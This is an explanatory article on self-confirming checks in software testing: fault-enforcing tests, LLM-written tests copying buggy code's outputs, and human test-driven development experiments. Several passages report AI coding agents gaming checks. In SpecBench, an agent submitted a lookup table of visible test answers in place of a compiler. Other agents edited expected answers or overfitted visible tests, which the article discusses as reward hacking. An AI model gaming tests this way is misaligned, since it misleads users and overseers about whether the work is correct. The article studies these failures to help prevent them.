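# Fixing the Specification Before the Solution to Prevent Self-Confirming Checks

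## What a self-confirming check is, and what fixing the check first changes

Specification-first development is the practice of deciding what a program must do, and how to check that it does, before writing it. Programmers have worked this way since at least the 1990s, mostly under the name of test-driven development. The practice has drawn new attention because of coding agents, which are AI systems built on large language models (LLMs) that write, run and revise software with little human help. These agents often write both the program and its tests, and tests that only record what the program already does will pass whether the program is right or wrong. Writing the tests first removes part of this problem, but which part depends on what exactly "first" means.

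### Specifications, checks and expected answers

A specification states what a solution must do. It can be a sentence, a few worked examples, a set of tests or a logical formula. A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects a solution. For software, the usual check is a test, which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. Researchers call the part of the test that supplies the expected answer its oracle.

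Test inputs are easy to produce, but expected answers are harder because nobody knows the right output in advance for most real programs. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) review 83 studies in which an LLM helps supply the oracle, and ask what justifies each verdict. An expected answer can be based on a description of the intended behavior or on the program's own code. If it is based on the code, the test will catch later changes but accept a bug that is already there. Just over half of the studies reach their verdicts without a specification.

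A shop's rule is that orders of 50 or more ship free, but a programmer writes code that waives the shipping charge only when the total is more than 50. The code is right except for orders of exactly 50, which it wrongly charges for shipping. Two colleagues each write a test for an order of 50. One reads the code and puts down "the customer pays" as the expected answer. The program does charge the customer, so the test passes, and the error now looks like intended behavior. The other reads the rule and puts down "free shipping", and the test fails. The two tests differ only in where the expected answer came from.

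The test copied from the code is a self-confirming check: it accepts a wrong solution because its author derived it from that solution or fitted it to it. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, study such checks under the name "fault-enforcing tests" and give an exact criterion. They run each test twice, on the faulty program and on the corrected one, and sort it by the two results. Applied to the shop:

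| Test | Faulty code (free above 50) | Correct code (free from 50) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 50, expects free shipping | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| Order of 50, expects a charge | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| Order of 80, expects free shipping | passes | passes | weak |
| Order of 20, expects free shipping | fails | fails | invalid |

The test with an order of 80 is consistent with the rule, but it isn't strict enough to catch this fault because both versions of the program pass it.

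Fault-enforcing tests can arise without bad intent. Many automatic test generators treat the code under test as correct and keep a test only if it passes on that code. As Charoosaei and colleagues point out, every test that survives this filter on a faulty program must be either weak or fault-enforcing. If a generator wrote the good test for the shop, the test would fail, and the generator would discard it or "repair" it until it passed. When someone later corrects the code to include orders of exactly 50, the fault-enforcing test fails, and a developer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

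### What writing the test first involves

Test-driven development (TDD) is a particular routine, and people often use its name for something looser. Kent Beck, in *Canon TDD*, sets out the version he popularized:

1. List the cases in which the new behavior should work.
2. Turn exactly one item on the list into a test that a computer can run.
3. Change the code until that test and all earlier ones pass.
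4. Tidy the code if it needs it, without changing what it does.
5. Return to the list until it is empty.

Programmers call the cycle Red, Green, Refactor, after the failing test, the passing test and the tidying. For the shop, the developer would write the test "an order of 50 ships free", watch it fail because no shipping code exists yet, write the code, and watch the test pass.

Beck also lists mistakes in TDD, two of which produce self-confirming checks. One is to delete assertions, the lines in a test that state what must be true, so that the test only appears to pass. The other is to copy the value the program computed and paste it in as the expected value, which "defeats double checking". Another mistake he lists is to write all the tests before any code. Strict TDD therefore fixes one small piece of the specification at a time, rather than the whole in advance, and the list of tests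 grows as the developer learns. Committing first is the more general idea that someone fixes the check before the solution exists and nobody silently changes it afterwards.

Now suppose the developer misreads "50 or more" as "more than 50". Working test-first, the developer writes a test that expects a shipping charge on an order of 50. The test fails at first because there is no code. The developer then writes code that charges shipping on an order of 50, and the test passes. The developer has followed every step of the cycle in the right order, but the code still wrongly charges the customer for shipping.

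The test and the code agree because both come from the same misreading. This check is not strictly self-confirming, since nobody took it from the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) list misread specifications and boundary cases among the errors that carry over from an LLM's code into its tests. They found that tests generated after faulty code caught fewer faults than tests generated before any code (14% against 25%). Writing the test first can keep the code from influencing it, but cannot keep a misreading from affecting both.

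### Five properties that "specification first" runs together

*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, September 2026) surveys 87 research and supporting records. It separately codes several things that the label "test-driven" lumps together: whether the test or the code comes first, where the test comes from, where the expected answer comes from, who may edit the test, and whether the final evaluation is isolated from the agent. Liang, Gan and colleagues coded the records in a single AI-assisted pass with no second coder, so the survey is weak evidence about how common any practice is, but its distinctions do not depend on how common the practices are. These distinctions suggest five properties that matter for self-confirming checks.

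"Test-first" literally promises only that someone wrote the check before the solution. Liang and colleagues add that preparing a test first does not establish that anyone saw it fail for a relevant reason. A test for the shop might fail because a software library is missing, which has nothing to do with shipping.

The author of a test written before the solution usually hasn't seen the solution, and the author of a later test usually has, but there are exceptions both ways. A colleague who has never opened the shop's code can write an independent test a year after the code went live. Conversely, *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article in a Thoughtworks series on programming with AI, observes that an agent can write a test at the same moment it plans the implementation. The article also describes a small trial in which some agents, told to write tests first, produced tests that re-ran the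 program's own code to get the "expected" answer. The equivalent for the shop would be a test that gets the program's charge on an order of 50 and then expects exactly that amount. Anyone could write such a test before the program exists, and it would accept any program that gives the same answer twice. The expected answer itself therefore has to be fixed in advance, and writing the test file early does not guarantee that.

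The author of the solution may also write the check, or a different person or model may write it. The work may also be split, with an LLM proposing the inputs and an older, trusted program supplying the expected answers. *TDD inside the agent loop* separates three arrangements: a human writes the tests, an agent writes them and a human reviews each one before the code is written, or the agent does everything. Its author says the last is by far the most common. Having a second agent write the check does not guarantee independence because, as Liang and colleagues note, two roles may share a model, a context or an incorrect specification. If both agents work from a summary that wrongly reads "free above 50", both will get an order of 50 wrong.

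Some of the systems in the survey lock a test once it exists, and others let the agent revise tests and code together. When a test passes only after an edit, the edit may have improved the specification or weakened it, and the pass alone does not show which. But in the case of the developer who misread the rule, a ban on all changes would preserve the wrong expected answer. The definition of committing first therefore rules out silent changes but allows open ones.

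A test the solver can see is part of the instructions. An example in which an order of 50 ships free would have corrected the developer's misreading of "50 or more", provided someone else had written the example. A hidden test cannot guide the solver, but it can measure whether the solution works on cases the solver did not prepare for.

A team can have any of these properties without the others, which matters when interpreting experiments. If agents given good tests in advance do better than agents given none, the reason may be that their target was clearer, that they had feedback to act on, or that they wrote code after the tests. Liang and colleagues make the same complaint about much of the literature, where comparisons of "tests" with "no tests" cannot separate these explanations.

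### Fitting the check to the output, and the output to the check

So far the check has been fitted to the solution, but a solution can also be fitted to the check. Suppose the shop's tests are correct, were written before the code, have been unchanged since, and cover three orders: 20 pays for shipping, 50 ships free, and 80 ships free. A program that waives the charge only for totals of exactly 50 and exactly 80 passes all three tests, but it wrongly charges a customer who spends 60.

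*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 large tasks, with one set of tests that the agent can run and a held-out set that it never sees. In an extreme case, an agent was asked to build a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a machine can execute. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table, and submitted the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had built a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent chose the lookup table because it selected on the visible score.

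Such deliberate tricks were rare in the data. More often, an agent built each feature to pass that feature's test, and the features failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. An output can therefore come to fit the check without any intent to deceive, and a check can come to fit the output in the same way.

Fixing the check first directly addresses the problem of fitting checks to outputs. If the expected answer for an order of 50 is on record before any code exists, and nobody quietly changes it later, then nobody can have copied it from the code. But the solver can still fit outputs to checks, and this may be easier when the check is both fixed and visible. Both problems occur in practice. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports an automated review of one of the team's models at work on training tasks, which flagged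 tampering with expected answers in 3.7% of attempts and overfitting to visible tests in 30%.

### Honest mistake or reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making behavior that earns a high score, or reward, more likely. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on a measure of success without doing what it was meant to capture. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists deleting tests and writing special cases for test inputs among the known forms in programming. The lookup-table compiler is a clear example. Self-confirming checks are less clear-cut, and whether one counts as reward hacking depends first on whether its result affects the reward.

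Many training and evaluation set-ups grade an agent with hidden tests, so the agent gains nothing by writing a bad test of its own. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, includes a grading rubric that covers one such test. The agent meant to verify that certain values lay between 0 and 1, but it wrote "at most 1 *or* at least 0", which is true of every number. The rubric allows that a test like this "may be an honest slip" and counts it as a reporting problem but not, on its own, as a hack.

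When the agent's own tests do decide the score, researchers define reward hacking differently. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes wrong solutions that pass because of badly designed tests from wrong solutions that pass because the agent actively exploited a leak or loophole. Another possible criterion is whether the agent knew its behavior was unwanted. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in its post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the models it caught exploiting scoring code showed that they knew users did not want this. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counts any edit to the test files as reward hacking, regardless of motive and even when the solution later proves correct. That rule is easy to apply, but it also counts repairs to tests that really were wrong, and Gomez's experiment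 used problems with defective tests.

In the shop example, it is sensible to say that the developer who misread the rule and the colleague who trusted the code and copied its answer both made mistakes. An agent that sees the correct test fail and changes the expected answer to "the customer pays" to raise its score is reward hacking. The remedy depends on what made the hack possible. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward, which call for a change in what earns reward, from gaps in the environment, which call for tighter constraints. Rewarding an agent for passing tests it wrote is a flaw in the reward, while letting it edit someone else's correct test is a gap in the environment.

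Training blurs this division because the update rule does not depend on motives. If a mistaken test gives a wrong program full marks, training reinforces whatever produced both, just as it would for a correct solution. An honest misreading of "50 or more" can therefore become a habit.

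## What happens to a test when its author has seen the code

An author who has read a program can mistake its output for the right answer, as one colleague did in the shop example. Konstantinou et al. measured how many faults LLMs miss for this reason.

### The experiment

The researchers took programming tasks from three public benchmarks: HumanEval+ (164 short Python problems), MBPP (974 introductory ones) and BigCodeBench (1,140 more realistic tasks that use 139 software libraries). Each task has an English description, a correct reference program and reference tests. The researchers used five models, none of them among the strongest of 2026: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 (70B), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

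The benchmarks contain only correct programs, so the researchers collected programs with subtle mistakes that LLMs really make. Each model wrote ten solutions to each task. The researchers kept those that ran without crashing but gave a wrong output on at least one reference test, then dropped those that failed more than half of the reference tests, since such faults are easy to find. From the rest, they kept the one program per task that failed the fewest tests.

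The models then wrote tests for these programs under three conditions, each in a new session. They saw the description alone, the description and the faulty program, or the faulty program alone. A model could repair tests that did not compile, but it did not revise tests that compiled but failed on the program. This avoids the filter described earlier, which keeps only passing tests. The researchers counted a fault as detected if the model wrote at least one test that revealed it.

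Another condition imitated an ordinary session with a coding assistant. The researchers gave the model the description, had it write a program, and then asked it for tests in the same conversation. To keep the faults the same across conditions, they replaced the model's program with the faulty one they had already collected, so the faulty program appeared in the conversation as the model's own work.

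### What the models lost by seeing the code

The 25% detection rate mentioned earlier is for tests written from the description alone, and the 14% is for tests written in the conversation that contained the code. Every model did worse with the code in its context, and all the differences below are statistically significant.

| Model | Points lost when the prompt included the code | Points lost when the conversation included the code |
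|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |

Models given both the description and the code mostly followed the code. They caught only 1.9 percentage points more faults than models given the code alone, and the difference was not significant for any model.

Konstantinou and colleagues also tried three prompting techniques that might have helped. In the first, the model summarizes the program in words before testing it. In chain-of-thought prompting, it first reasons about the expected behavior. In chain-of-verification, it drafts the tests, answers questions meant to expose mistakes in them, and then revises. All three left the code in view, and on average they caught 15.5, 13.4 and 13.4 points fewer faults than plain prompting from the description. Showing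 the code without any of these techniques lowered fault detection by 13.2 points, so the techniques did not reduce the loss. Built-in reasoning did not help either. In the conversation condition, detection fell by almost the same amount for GPT-5-mini, which used it, as for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did not.

The descriptions in these benchmarks may be unusually clear, which would favor tests written from them alone, so the researchers repeated the MBPP part with descriptions that earlier work had deliberately made vaguer or less complete. Tests written from these descriptions alone still caught 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written from a description together with the code.

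### Why the expected answers are the likely cause

The 4,374 tests that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from the description alone caught more faults than the 7,789 it wrote under chain-of-verification, so a larger number of tests does not explain the result.

Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, does not explain it either. It was above 94% in all but two of the 35 combinations of model and condition, and higher coverage did not reliably go with more detected faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a replication study, likewise warns that coverage measured on buggy code may be a poor guide to whether the tests will detect the bug.

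The most informative comparison comes from looking at inputs and expected answers separately. An input *triggers* a fault if the faulty program and the correct one respond to it differently, whatever answer the test expects. In the shop, an order of 50 triggers the fault and an order of 80 does not. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though they often triggered the fewest of any condition. Models that had read the code therefore often chose an order that triggered the fault but wrote down the wrong expected charge. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that the quality of the expected answers probably explains the difference, though they did not grade those answers directly.

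### Isolation, not order

In the description-only condition, which the paper calls the "test-driven workflow", the model wrote its tests after the faulty programs already existed, but in a fresh session that did not contain them. No model wrote a program after the tests. The experiment therefore measures what an author gains from not seeing the code. It doesn't show whether writing tests first has any further effect, such as leading to better programs.

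To measure the effect of order separately, researchers would need to vary it while holding isolation fixed, for example by comparing tests written before the program with tests written afterwards by a model that was not shown the code. If isolation is all that matters, the two sets should catch the same number of faults. A team that already has code can still get independent tests by asking for them in a new session that contains only the specification.

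### A simple model of the loss

A small calculation shows how much isolation can achieve. Let

- *r* be the chance that the test inputs reach the fault;
- *s* be the chance that the test's author shares the misreading behind the fault, and so expects the wrong answer anyway;
- *k* be the chance that an author who would otherwise have expected the right answer copies the code's answer instead.

An author who has not seen the code catches the fault if the inputs reach it and there is no shared misreading. An author who has seen the code must also avoid copying:

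detection without seeing the code = *r*(1 − *s*)

detection after seeing the code = *r*(1 − *s*)(1 − *k*)

Dividing the second line by the first gives 1 − *k* = 0.14 / 0.25 = 0.56, so *k* is about 0.44. Because of copying, the author misses a little under half of the faults that an isolated author would have caught.

Out of 100 faulty programs, an author who has seen the code misses 86. Isolation would recover 11 of those, but the other 75 would still be missed. The two detection rates are not enough to explain why. If the tests reach half of the faults (*r* = 0.5) and a misreading hides half of those (*s* = 0.5), the detection rate is 25%, and a clearer specification could double it. The rate is also 25% if *r* is 0.25 and *s* is zero, but then all the misses come from poor inputs, and a clearer description of the expected answers would not help.

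The model is crude, and several of its simplifications affect *k*. It assumes authors choose equally good inputs whether or not they have seen the code. The triggering results suggest that authors who have read the code often choose better ones, in which case the rate of copying must exceed 0.44 to produce the same loss. If reading the code raised *r* from 0.5 to 0.6, *k* would be 0.53. The headline rates are also approximate. The five losses in the table's last column average 12.7 points rather than 11, which would put *k* at about 0.5.

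The model also treats a whole set of tests as a single test. One correct test in the set is enough to catch a fault, so *k* may underestimate how often the test author copies individual answers. The parameter *s* combines every other way of getting the answer wrong, including arithmetic slips. The researchers selected for subtle faults, so 25% is not an estimate of how often isolated tests detect faults in general.

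### Why most faults escape an isolated author

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), the model that wrote the tests never saw the code, so it had no faulty answer to copy. When it received only a short request like one a programmer might get, plus an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases, its tests caught 18 of 30 faulty programs. When it also received the full list of rules, its tests caught all 30.

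Many of the misses came from inputs that nobody tried. One task was to write a function that keeps a number between a lower and an upper limit, and some of the programs failed to check that the limits were in the right order. Testers without the rules caught this in only two of six programs. In other cases, they tried a relevant input but guessed the wrong output. For a function that formats durations, they expected "1h 0m 0s" where the rules required "1h". Haeri and Ghelichi designed the tasks so that the short requests would hide such cases, which makes the gap larger than it would be with fuller requests.

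Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, gave agents the corrected code for 90 real bugs from Google's software, so there was again no faulty answer to copy. Some agents wrote tests straight away, while others first wrote a contract, a list of what each function requires and guarantees. Given five attempts at each bug, agents that wrote a contract detected 63.2% of the bugs, compared with 53.4% for the others.

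Even when a contract described the relevant behavior, the tests often missed the bug. This happened in 110 attempts, which the researchers sorted by cause using another LLM. In 73 of them, about two thirds, the inputs were too simple or the tests left out a whole scenario, while 20 had weak or missing assertions. The large share of failures from poor inputs suggests that *r* is a serious limit even when the author knows the rule. Similarly, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that taking expected answers from a description improved fault detection, but people still had to check the tests.

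### Actual behavior or intended behavior

Test generators were copying expected answers from code before LLMs. EvoSuite and Randoop, two widely studied generators for Java, run the program and record what it does as the expected answer. Researchers hoped that LLMs could do better, because names and comments in the code give clues about what the programmer intended.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested models on code from 24 Java projects. Each model saw a correct assertion next to either the correct code or a slightly altered, faulty version, and was asked whether the assertion was right. When shown the whole surrounding class, DeepSeek V3 accepted the correct assertions 55% of the time next to correct code, but only 39% of the time next to faulty code. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 60% to 47%. Replacing descriptive test and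 variable names with meaningless ones lowered accuracy by as much as 15 points.

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to write tests rather than judge them. On HumanEval, 80.4% of the tests were correct when the models saw the description with correct code, compared with 57.1% when they saw it with incorrect code. On 41 examples from real projects, the models detected 13.5% of bugs when shown correct code and 7.1% when shown incorrect code. Huang and colleagues report that models were less easily misled by code they had written themselves, which would be encouraging for agents that test their own work. But in the 2026 experiment, detection fell by 8 to 18 points even when the faulty program appeared in the conversation as the model's own answer.

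Comparing correct with incorrect code exaggerates the practical harm of seeing buggy code, because a tester who has the correct code already has the right answers. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, therefore also tried removing the code. They tested 11 models on 318 Java methods from real projects, each with a known bug and its correction. One method should compare two pieces of text regardless of how they are stored. The buggy version treats "abc" as different from "abc" stored in another format, and a model that read it wrote a test asserting that they differ.

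The researchers varied what the models saw, and counted the tests that endorsed the bug (fault-enforcing tests, in the terms used above) and the tests that caught it:

| What the test writer saw | Tests that endorsed the bug | Tests that caught the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for errors first | 3.85% | 3.06% |
| Buggy code and an LLM's description of it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
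| The description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| A description written after looking for errors | 1.91% | 4.98% |

Warning the model about errors barely changed the results while the code stayed in view. The same kind of analysis helped a good deal when the model used it to write a description and the test writer saw only that description. Removing the code is still an imperfect remedy, because a description written from the code can preserve its bugs. This happened in 15% and 21% of the last-row descriptions inspected for two of the models. A test based on such a description can encode the bug even though its author never saw the code.

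More capable models may be more prone to this problem. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how many bug-catching tests a model wrote from corrected code and how many bug-endorsing tests it wrote from buggy code. A model that understands a program better can also describe the program's mistakes more accurately in its tests.

Expected results copied from faulty code can stay in a project's tests for a long time. Charoosaei and colleagues planted small faults in 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code and had up to six rounds to make them pass. Between 8% and 17% of the tests were fault-enforcing, meaning they treated the faulty behavior as correct. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and the usual filter, which discards failing tests, would have removed those. In one SciPy example,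 the planted fault made an ordinary call raise an error, and the generated test recorded the error as the expected result.

The researchers then followed the fault-enforcing tests through the later history of each project. At the end, 83% to 91% of them still enforced their fault, and most of the others had stopped doing so only because someone had rewritten the relevant code. The developers' own tests later caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

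### Self-tests that confirm without challenging

An agent can also mislead itself when nobody has shown it a solution. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write verifiers, programs that accept or reject any proposed solution to a task. The agents saw the instructions and the working environment, and could try out their verifiers on example solutions they made up. The researchers then ran each verifier on hidden valid and invalid solutions, across 222 tasks.

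The 19 models' verifiers mostly made the opposite error from the faulty shop test. They rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions, but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. In the records the researchers analyzed in detail, about nine in ten wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task.

Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers to find out why the agents had not noticed the faults. Eight had passed the agents' own tests. In one case, the task was to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a Python charting library, and the verifier rejected any fix that changed files in a certain folder, although the task contained no such rule. All of the agent's example fixes changed files elsewhere, so the verifier accepted them. It then rejected all four valid solutions in the hidden set. The researchers call this *confirmatory self-testing*, in which the agent confirms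 that its verifier accepts a chosen solution but never checks whether the verifier's other conditions follow from the task.

More examples of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. Neither would invalid examples, because the verifier could reject them for the wrong reason. The agent needed a valid solution that differed from its first idea, such as a fix in the other folder. For the remaining eight failed verifiers, the agent never got a valid example accepted, sometimes because it had used up its allowance for running code, but submitted the verifier anyway. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain known failures, and most came from one model, GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show how common either pattern is.

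In the simple model, confirmatory self-testing is closer to *s* than to *k*. The agent had no faulty program to copy, but its verifier and its examples relied on the same unfounded assumption. Hiding other people's solutions from the agent cannot fix this shared assumption. Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each condition in a verifier back to the instructions, then trying a valid solution that varies something the instructions leave open. They have not tested how well this works.

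## Experiments on test-first programming with human developers

In experiments with human programmers, one person writes both the program and the tests, and the researchers vary which comes first. These experiments go back more than twenty years. They are the most direct evidence on order, because the experiments on LLMs varied what the test writer could see, not the order of the work. In the closest comparisons, people who wrote each test first did not produce better programs than people who wrote it a few minutes after the code.

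### How the experiments work

Researchers usually recruit students or professional programmers, teach them the methods, and give them a few hours to write a small program. Two common tasks are scoring a bowling game (*Bowling Scorekeeper*) and steering a vehicle around obstacles on a grid (*Mars Rover*). The researchers then run each program through their own tests, which participants never see. The share of these tests that a program passes is its *external quality*. Tests that participants write don't count toward this measure.

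How to interpret a difference in quality depends on the comparison group. In iterative test-last development, programmers work in the same short cycles as in TDD but write each test after the code it checks, so a difference between the two groups suggests that the order matters. In a waterfall process, programmers write the whole program before testing any of it, so a difference between TDD and waterfall could come from the order, the length of the cycles, or how much testing the programmers did.

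The hidden tests are also an imperfect measure. In *Test cases as a measurement instrument in experimentation*, Dieste, Uyaguari and colleagues (2021) scored the same programs from two companies with two sets of tests, one based on the researchers' judgment and the other on a systematic technique for choosing inputs. Both sets ran nearly every line of a correct solution, but a single program's scores could differ by as much as 60 points. At one company, TDD scored 15.9 points worse on one set and 6.3 points worse on the other. At the second company, it scored 14.1 and 6.9 points better. None of these four differences was statistically significant. Within each company, the TDD effect had the same direction on both sets but was less than half as large on one as on the other, so the exact point difference in any such experiment is not very reliable.

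### Twelve experiments with the same comparison

*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest set of results. It covers 12 experiments with 411 participants, 59 of them professionals at four companies and the rest students at eight universities. Every experiment compared test-driven development (TDD) with iterative test-last development, and no participant had used either method before. Participants had two and a half hours per task. At the companies, everyone used iterative test-last on the first day and TDD on the last, with a different task each time. At some of the universities, each student used only one method.

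On average, quality was 7.1 points lower with TDD. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher, so the result does not establish that TDD is worse, but it makes a large average benefit among beginners unlikely. Results varied widely, from 28.6 points lower with TDD at one university to 17.1 points higher at a company with only eight participants. Three of the 12 experiments found a significant difference, and all three favored iterative test-last.

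The 7-point gap is probably too large, because at one university every student appears to have used iterative test-last for the bowling task and TDD for the rover task. The university's published averages for test-last and bowling are identical, as are those for TDD and the rover. Across the 12 experiments, rover programs scored about 20 points lower than bowling programs whichever method people used, and this university reported the 28.6-point gap. A rough recalculation from the other 11 published estimates puts TDD about 4.5 points behind, with an interval from about 11 points behind to 2 ahead. The researchers' own analysis by task gives similar figures, with TDD 2.8 points behind on bowling and 4.4 behind on the rover.

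Confusing the effect of the task with the effect of the method can also make TDD look good. In *An industry experiment on the effects of test-driven development*, 24 professionals used both TDD and iterative test-last development on several tasks, and TDD on the bowling task clearly outperformed test-last on the rover task. Santos and colleagues later concluded that the task affects quality more than the method does.

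Professionals lost more points with TDD than students did (10.1 against 5.8), but the difference was not significant. Professionals wrote better programs than students with either method. Professionals with more testing experience tended to lose more with TDD, which fits the researchers' suggestion that old habits interfere with a new method. Among students, more programming experience tended to go with better results from TDD. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, some with very few participants.

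Other company experiments by some of the same researchers had mixed results. *Does the performance of TDD hold across software companies and premises?* (Santos, Järvinen and colleagues, 2018) reports four small experiments with 33 professionals in total at the Finnish companies F-Secure and Bittium. Iterative test-last did better in three of them, and the pooled gap was 7.0 points, again with an interval that just includes zero. However, the scores were very low, mostly because people finished so little in a session of just over two hours. At Bittium, programs written with TDD passed 2.5% of the hidden tests on average, compared with 15.5% for iterative test-last.

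At the gaming company Paf, TDD performed slightly better than both iterative test-last and the developers' usual way of working. In *Improving Development Practices through Experimentation*, Santos, Spisak and colleagues (2018) thought the advantage over the usual way was too small to recommend that the company switch. Paf was probably also one of the four companies in the 12 experiments, so this result may not be independent evidence.

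### Short cycles rather than order

The labels in these experiments describe what researchers told people to do, and people do not always comply. Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, looked at what programmers actually did. They installed a tool that logged the work of 39 professionals on up to three tasks each and divided it into cycles, each of which ended when all the tests passed. This gave 82 usable logs. For each one, the researchers measured four features:

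- how long a typical cycle lasted;
- how much the cycles varied in length;
- what share of the cycles began with a test;
- what share of the cycles went into tidying existing code.

They then pooled all the logs, whichever method the programmer was supposed to be using, and looked for the simplest equation that predicted quality well. Starting from all four features, they removed whatever added too little to the prediction. The share of test-first cycles dropped out, which left:

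quality = 77.7 − 0.34 × (cycle length in minutes) − 0.43 × (variation in cycle length in minutes) − 0.25 × (percentage of cycles spent tidying)

In this equation, shortening the typical cycle from about 50 minutes, the longest in the data, to the average of eight corresponds to a gain of 14 points, and shortening it from eight minutes to five adds only about one more. The evidence for cycle length was modest (p = 0.04), and the evidence for steadiness did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.09). Programmers with short cycles also tended to have steady ones, so the two are hard to separate. The negative figure for tidying was a surprise. Fucci and colleagues suspect that programmers often added new, untested code while they tidied.

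Nobody assigned cycle lengths at random, so better programmers may simply work in shorter steps. The equation also explains only 12% of the variation in quality. Dropping order from the equation does not show that order has no effect. On average, people started with a test in only a third of their cycles, and the quarter who did this most often did it in about half of their cycles or more. The data therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if someone wrote every test first.

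Pančur and Ciglarič used a more direct test, running two controlled experiments that fixed the length of the cycles and varied only the order of testing and coding. According to Fucci and colleagues, Pančur and Ciglarič also found no evidence that order affects quality or productivity. The pair suspected that TDD had looked better in other studies because the comparison groups worked in much larger steps.

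### Why many earlier studies favored TDD

Much of the older literature is more favorable. Rafique and Misic, in *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, combined 27 studies and found a small positive effect on quality overall and a much larger one in industrial studies. Santos and colleagues collected 36 earlier studies, 28 of which reported better quality with TDD. Most were case studies of real projects, often lasting months or years. One at Microsoft found an improvement of up to 90%, measured by reported bugs. Another, at IBM, found that quality improved by 40–50% with no significant change in productivity.

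Nearly all of these studies compared TDD with waterfall development. Only five of the 36 used iterative test-last as the comparison, and four of those gave a figure for quality. Three of the figures were close to zero (−3%, −3% and +2.5%), while the fourth, from a case study, was +96%. According to Santos and colleagues' summary of the meta-analysis, TDD did better than waterfall but worse than iterative test-last in the part that put the results on a common scale.

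The three ways of working differ as follows:

| Method | When people write tests | Length of a cycle | Do people write tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDD | Before each piece of code | Minutes | Yes, in every cycle |
| Iterative test-last | After each piece of code | Minutes | Yes, in every cycle |
| Waterfall | After the whole program | The whole project | Often few or none |

The advantage of TDD over waterfall is the sum of two steps in this table:

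(TDD − waterfall) = (TDD − iterative test-last) + (iterative test-last − waterfall)

The first term is the effect of order, which was near zero or slightly negative in the experiments above. If that also holds on real projects, most of the advantage in the case studies must come from the second term, which combines the effects of working in short cycles and of testing at all. Suppose TDD beats waterfall by 18 points and trails iterative test-last by four. Iterative test-last would then beat waterfall by 22 points, and researchers who compared only TDD and waterfall would credit the 18-point gain to writing tests first, even though that order had reduced the gain by four points.

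In an experiment by George and Williams, professionals who worked in pairs produced programs of 18% higher quality with TDD, but their productivity was 14% lower. Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano (2005), in *On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming*, point out that the comparison group was supposed to test at the end, but most of its members never tested at all. The experiment therefore compared people who wrote tests with people who mostly didn't.

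Case studies are further complicated because they usually compare different systems built by different teams, and some teams adopted pair programming or other new practices along with TDD. At IBM, the baseline was earlier work with only ad hoc unit testing. A team that now tests late or rarely may still see real gains from TDD, since it would bring short cycles and regular tests, but the case studies don't show that such a team needs to write the tests first.

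Writing tests first could also help indirectly, by leading people to write more tests. Erdogmus and colleagues designed their experiment around this possibility. Third-year students in Turin built the bowling program one small feature at a time, writing tests either before or after the code for each feature. The test-first students wrote more tests on average, and students who wrote more tests tended to be more productive. The lowest quality scores also rose with the number of tests in both groups. Yet the test-first group did not produce better programs overall, and its quality was about 3% lower in the compilation by Santos and colleagues. The researchers assigned the order but not the number of tests, so abler students may simply have written more tests and more working code.

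### Novices, small tasks and short sessions

Supporters of TDD can reasonably object that the controlled experiments test it under poor conditions. The participants had only just learned the method, the tasks were small (the researchers' own rover program has 295 lines), and each session lasted an afternoon at most. TDD is also supposed to make old code safer to change, but that matters little when work on the program ends after two and a half hours. Santos and colleagues make most of these points themselves.

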